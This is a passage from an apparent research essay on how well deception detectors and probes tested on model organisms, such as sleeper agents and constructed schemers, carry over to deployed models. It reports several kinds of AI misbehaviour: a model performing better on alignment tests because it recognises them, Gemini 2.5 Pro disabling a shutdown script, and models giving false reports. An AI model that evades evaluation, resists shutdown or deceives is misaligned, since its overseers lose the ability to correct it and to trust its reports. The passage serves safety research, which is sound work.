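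The test model also has to be hard for a reason that might apply to the deployed model. If the signal a probe looks for is faint compared with everything else the test model represents, the test is probably hard in a relevant way. A test model that has lost the ability to write coherent answers is hard too, but a method's success on it is little evidence about a model that still has that ability.

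### Three purposes of model organisms

How much a result shows also depends on the model organism's purpose. Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms in *Three types of model organism*. The last two columns of the table show how the reasoning above applies to detectors.

| Type | Purpose | Example | If a detector succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make the problem at least as hard as the real one | Sleeper agents | It should also work on real cases, if they really are no harder | It may still work on easier real cases |
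| Natural | Show how a flaw could arise in realistic training | Models that become broadly harmful after narrow training | It may work on flaws that arise in the same way | It will probably miss such flaws |
| Constructed | Build the feared kind of model directly | A model trained to scheme according to a written specification | It may work on real cases, if the organism resembles them inside | This is a warning, unless the construction made detection unusually hard |

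Worst-case organisms offer the strongest reassurance, because the argument holds as long as real cases are no harder, even if the organisms are unrealistic. One commenter thought that hoping real cases are no harder showed a poor security mindset, and said that organisms can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the organism is strictly harder, rather than just hoping it is.

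The sleeper agents show how hard it is to have such reasons. They were a worst case for safety training, but a very simple probe detected the same kind of behaviour almost perfectly. Ward also counts AuditBench as a set of worst-case model organisms. AuditBench trains its models not to confess, which makes them harder to question but doesn't necessarily make the hidden behaviour harder to read from activations.

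A worst-case test of a probe would need a model organism with a weak internal signal, and the surest way to produce one would be to train the organism against the probe itself. It would be impressive if the probe still worked, but its failure would be little evidence about a deployed model that nobody had trained that way.

Natural organisms have a different limitation. Researchers can use them to show that a realistic change to training can make a model misbehave, but if one change doesn't, a slightly different one still might. For constructed organisms, Ward recommends building several through independent training methods and trusting the behaviour they have in common, which is the same strategy as testing cholesterol in many species.

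### What should researchers test on?

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defends model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, because researchers know what is wrong with them. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that researchers can improve their methods on these models, where "the misalignment is constructed to be evaluable", and then apply what they learn where nobody can evaluate alignment reliably. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports model organisms on similar grounds and adds that outsiders could build them to audit the safety methods that companies use internally.

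One objection is that model organisms are easy to evaluate, while the models people worry about most will not be. Hubinger partly agrees. He says the misalignment found in production models by late 2025 was easy to detect, because the models wrote down their misaligned reasoning and misbehaved in staged scenarios. He proposes building harder organisms, including some whose misalignment researchers can detect only by examining the model's internals. He also wants organisms trained on long tasks such as running a business, which he expects to reward gathering resources and influence. He suspects the best evidence that a training process is safe will eventually have to come from testing it on organisms first.

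Two other studies that use organisms warn against trusting a score without knowing how the organism was made. Szablewski and colleagues compared seven ways of planting the same quirk. Wang and colleagues require an organism to show its planted behaviour reliably, keep the original model's abilities, and have outputs and activations that look natural on ordinary prompts. Four of the earlier projects they reviewed, including Szablewski and colleagues' study, had all measured how often the planted behaviour appeared. Only one of the four had fully reported whether the model kept its knowledge, and none had reported whether its written reasoning still looked natural.

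These checks would remove many bad test models, but they compare the organism with the well-behaved model it came from. An organism could pass every check and still have a flaw that looks nothing like a natural one. A model that became misaligned during months of ordinary training might also differ from its earlier versions in ways that these checks would flag as unnatural.

Hubinger is more optimistic about methods that read a model's internals than about tests of behaviour. He expects behavioural tests to become less reliable as models improve, because a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly. He sees no similar fundamental reason for internals to become harder to read, since a more capable model isn't clearly better at deceiving without thinking about it. The finding that retrained probes usually improve with model size fits this view.

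Even if he is right that there is no fundamental obstacle, current methods could still stop working. An older dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, raises a problem for methods that explain how a model computes its answers. By the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, the small model GPT-2 already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a crude baseline. One participant estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. A 90% explanation might therefore cover only abilities that weaker and less worrying models already had. The other participant replied that the differences relevant to safety may be concentrated in a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, so explaining those could be enough. The objection is weaker for probes, which only have to detect a property, not explain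 the rest of the model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to work on current models and real problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team argues that toy models, very small language models and constructed model organisms are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thinks it learned far more from trying them on practical tasks than from measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on new kinds of input, but this was mostly false.

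The team's leading example of the alternative is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but this was because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This was a real problem in a model Anthropic was about to release, so nobody had to extrapolate from a test model. But nobody knew the true rate, so the researchers couldn't check the 8% against it. Subtracting the direction might have uncovered only some of the misbehaviour, or caused some of it.

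DeepMind's team acknowledges that researchers can also fit their methods too closely to a practical task. A lie detector that only catches explicit plans to lie could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. The team doesn't reject model organisms altogether, and it praises an exercise in which researchers had to find a goal that others had planted in a model. Participants in *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, a comment thread about the announcement, largely agreed that organisms work for testing the narrow phenomenon they were designed to test, and that ordinary models are better for open-ended exploration. They disagreed about how to develop new methods. One thought this work should rely more on organisms than on the problems of current models.

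### Does natural misbehaviour leave as simple a trace?

If methods that work on highly compressible models also work on messier ones, the worry about planted cases mostly disappears, because a method that finds a planted flaw should also find a natural one. The best reason to doubt this transfer is that narrow training rewards a model for shifting its activations in the same way on every input, and broad training doesn't. When researchers introduced quirks less directly, through a model's normal preference training or another model's answers, activation oracles usually had much more trouble reading them.

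Some evidence supports the other side. Refusal comes from ordinary chat training, and in some models a single direction comes close to controlling it. In the small arithmetic experiment, reinforcement learning without planted behaviour moved activations mostly along one direction.

Whether success on a test model is evidence about another model may depend on how the misbehaviour arises. Hubinger thinks most of the misalignment found by late 2025 came from models adopting characters they had learned to imitate in pretraining. A character that affects everything a model writes could plausibly leave a broad, simple trace. He worries more about long training on tasks that reward planning and influence, which could create goals that no earlier character had. There is less reason to expect those goals to show up as one prominent direction, and researchers can't learn much about them from models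 that have only adopted a bad character.

### Can researchers find natural cases with known answers?

Natural cases would break the extrapolator's circle, because researchers could test detectors on the kind of model they care about. Some cases are already available. For example, models developed in China give false answers about sensitive political topics, and researchers can use an AI agent's action logs to show that its report was untrue. Researchers can establish that these statements are false, but it is harder to show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

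Experiments can sometimes settle the question of a model's intent. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This is good evidence that confusion caused the behaviour. However, the experiment relied on the model writing down its reasoning honestly enough to suggest what to test.

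That dependence could bias any collection of natural cases towards the easy ones. Suppose that a model's written reasoning reveals the deception in 60% of its deceptive answers, and that a probe catches 90% of these but only 20% of the rest. Researchers who can confirm deception only when the reasoning reveals it will report that the probe catches 90% of deceptive answers, when the true figure is 62%. The test of trained lies described earlier also kept only lies whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

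With natural organisms, researchers know exactly how they changed the training, so they can compare the result with a model trained without the change. But the more realistic the training, the less certain they can be about what the model learned from it. Forcing the model to learn a particular behaviour makes them more certain, but then they have to ask again whether a model would have learned it that way by itself.
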